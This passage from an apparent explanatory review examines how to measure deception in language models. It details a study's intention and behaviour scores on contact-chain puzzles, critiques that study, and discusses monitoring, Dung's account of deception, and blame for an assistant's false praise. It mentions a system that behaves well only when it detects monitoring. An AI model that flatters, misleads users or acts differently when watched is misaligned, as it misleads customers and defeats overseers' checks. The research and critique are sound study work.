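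### Scoring intention and behaviour on ordinary prompts

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, a study from August 2025, tries to measure intention without giving models any reason to deceive. The researchers gave 16 models logic puzzles about who can contact whom. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" in random order, and contacts can pass a message on. The model must say whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. Half of the basic puzzles have a complete chain, so the answer is yes, and the rest are missing one link, so the answer is no.

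The intention score compares a model's accuracy on the two kinds of puzzle. Suppose it answers correctly for 90 per cent of complete chains and 60 per cent of broken ones. Its score is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.6, or about 0.41. A positive score means the model tends to invent links, and a negative one means it tends to overlook real ones. The researchers also asked whether the first person *cannot* contact the last, and averaged the two results to cancel out any preference for the words "yes" or "no".

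To calculate the behaviour score, the researchers followed each broken chain with a question about a shorter part of it that included the gap. They treated the answer to this easier question as the model's real belief. The score is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. If the model in the example answered the short question correctly after three quarters of its errors on broken chains, its score would be 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, before the same correction for wording.

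The chains contained between 3 and 80 people, with 1,000 questions for each length and type. Both scores generally rose as the chains got longer. The behaviour score started to rise at 20 people for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and at 5 for the weaker Phi-4. Phi-4's scores fell again on the longest chains, where it seemed to be guessing. Across all models, the two scores had a rank correlation of more than 0.69. Of the four models the researchers examined most closely, o3-mini tended to overlook links, while the other three tended to invent them. Newer models usually had lower scores, but GPT-4.1 had a higher intention score than GPT-4o.

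The researchers say neither score alone can establish deception, because a high intention score may reflect a consistent mistake and a high behaviour score may come from guessing on hard questions. They regard high scores on both as strong evidence of deception.

That conclusion is too strong, because a model could score high on both without deceiving anyone. Suppose it loses track of a long list and says yes whenever it can't find a gap. It will do better on complete chains than on broken ones, which raises its intention score, and better on the shorter follow-up question, which raises its behaviour score. Both scores will increase with the length of the chain, and they will be correlated because they partly count the same errors.

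Shkolnikov adds that the answer to a later, easier question does not reveal what a model believed when it answered the harder one, and that the study does not show how a wrong answer would benefit the model. The study also has no receiver who acts on the answer, so it does not test the gain or rationality conditions.

Another experiment in the study supports the simpler explanation. The researchers told GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed. This pushed the intention score towards inventing links but hardly changed the behaviour score. If the behaviour score measured how often a model says what it knows to be false, it should have risen when the user hoped for a particular answer. Instead, it depended mainly on the length of the chain.

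### Monitoring, explanation and blame

A shop that monitors thousands of conversations needs a functional definition. The shop can measure what customers believed and bought, and correct an assistant that keeps misleading customers, without deciding whether the assistant planned it. Smith and colleagues agree that developers can often deal with flattery this way, by measuring it and changing the training. They are more worried about a system that detects monitoring and behaves well only because of it. Monitoring only the effects would not reveal this until the system had misled someone.

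To explain why a model misled someone, researchers need to know which internal states or incentives produced its answer. Ward and colleagues' test for intention and Berger's definition suggest what to look for, and Shkolnikov's experiment with Amy shows how to test part of it. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, offers more than a yes-or-no test. To meet Dung's low minimum requirement for being able to deceive, a system must be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung then compares systems on five dimensions: skill, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and situational awareness. A firefly and a poker player could both meet the minimum but differ greatly on most of these dimensions.

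Blame usually depends on intention, but the intention that matters may belong to a person. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* looks for it in a system's design, by asking whether the designers chose that design to cause a particular outcome. The same question arises for a shop that knowingly leaves a faulty update in place. If the shop would have fixed the fault had it been guaranteed the same sales, it kept the assistant's false praise for the sake of those sales. The shop can then be to blame even if the assistant has no intentions. A shop that never checked may also be to blame, for carelessness.

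In Shkolnikov's view, blaming the assistant itself would require showing that it chose its words for their effect on the customer and that the goal behind them was its own. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that has established the second point for any language model.
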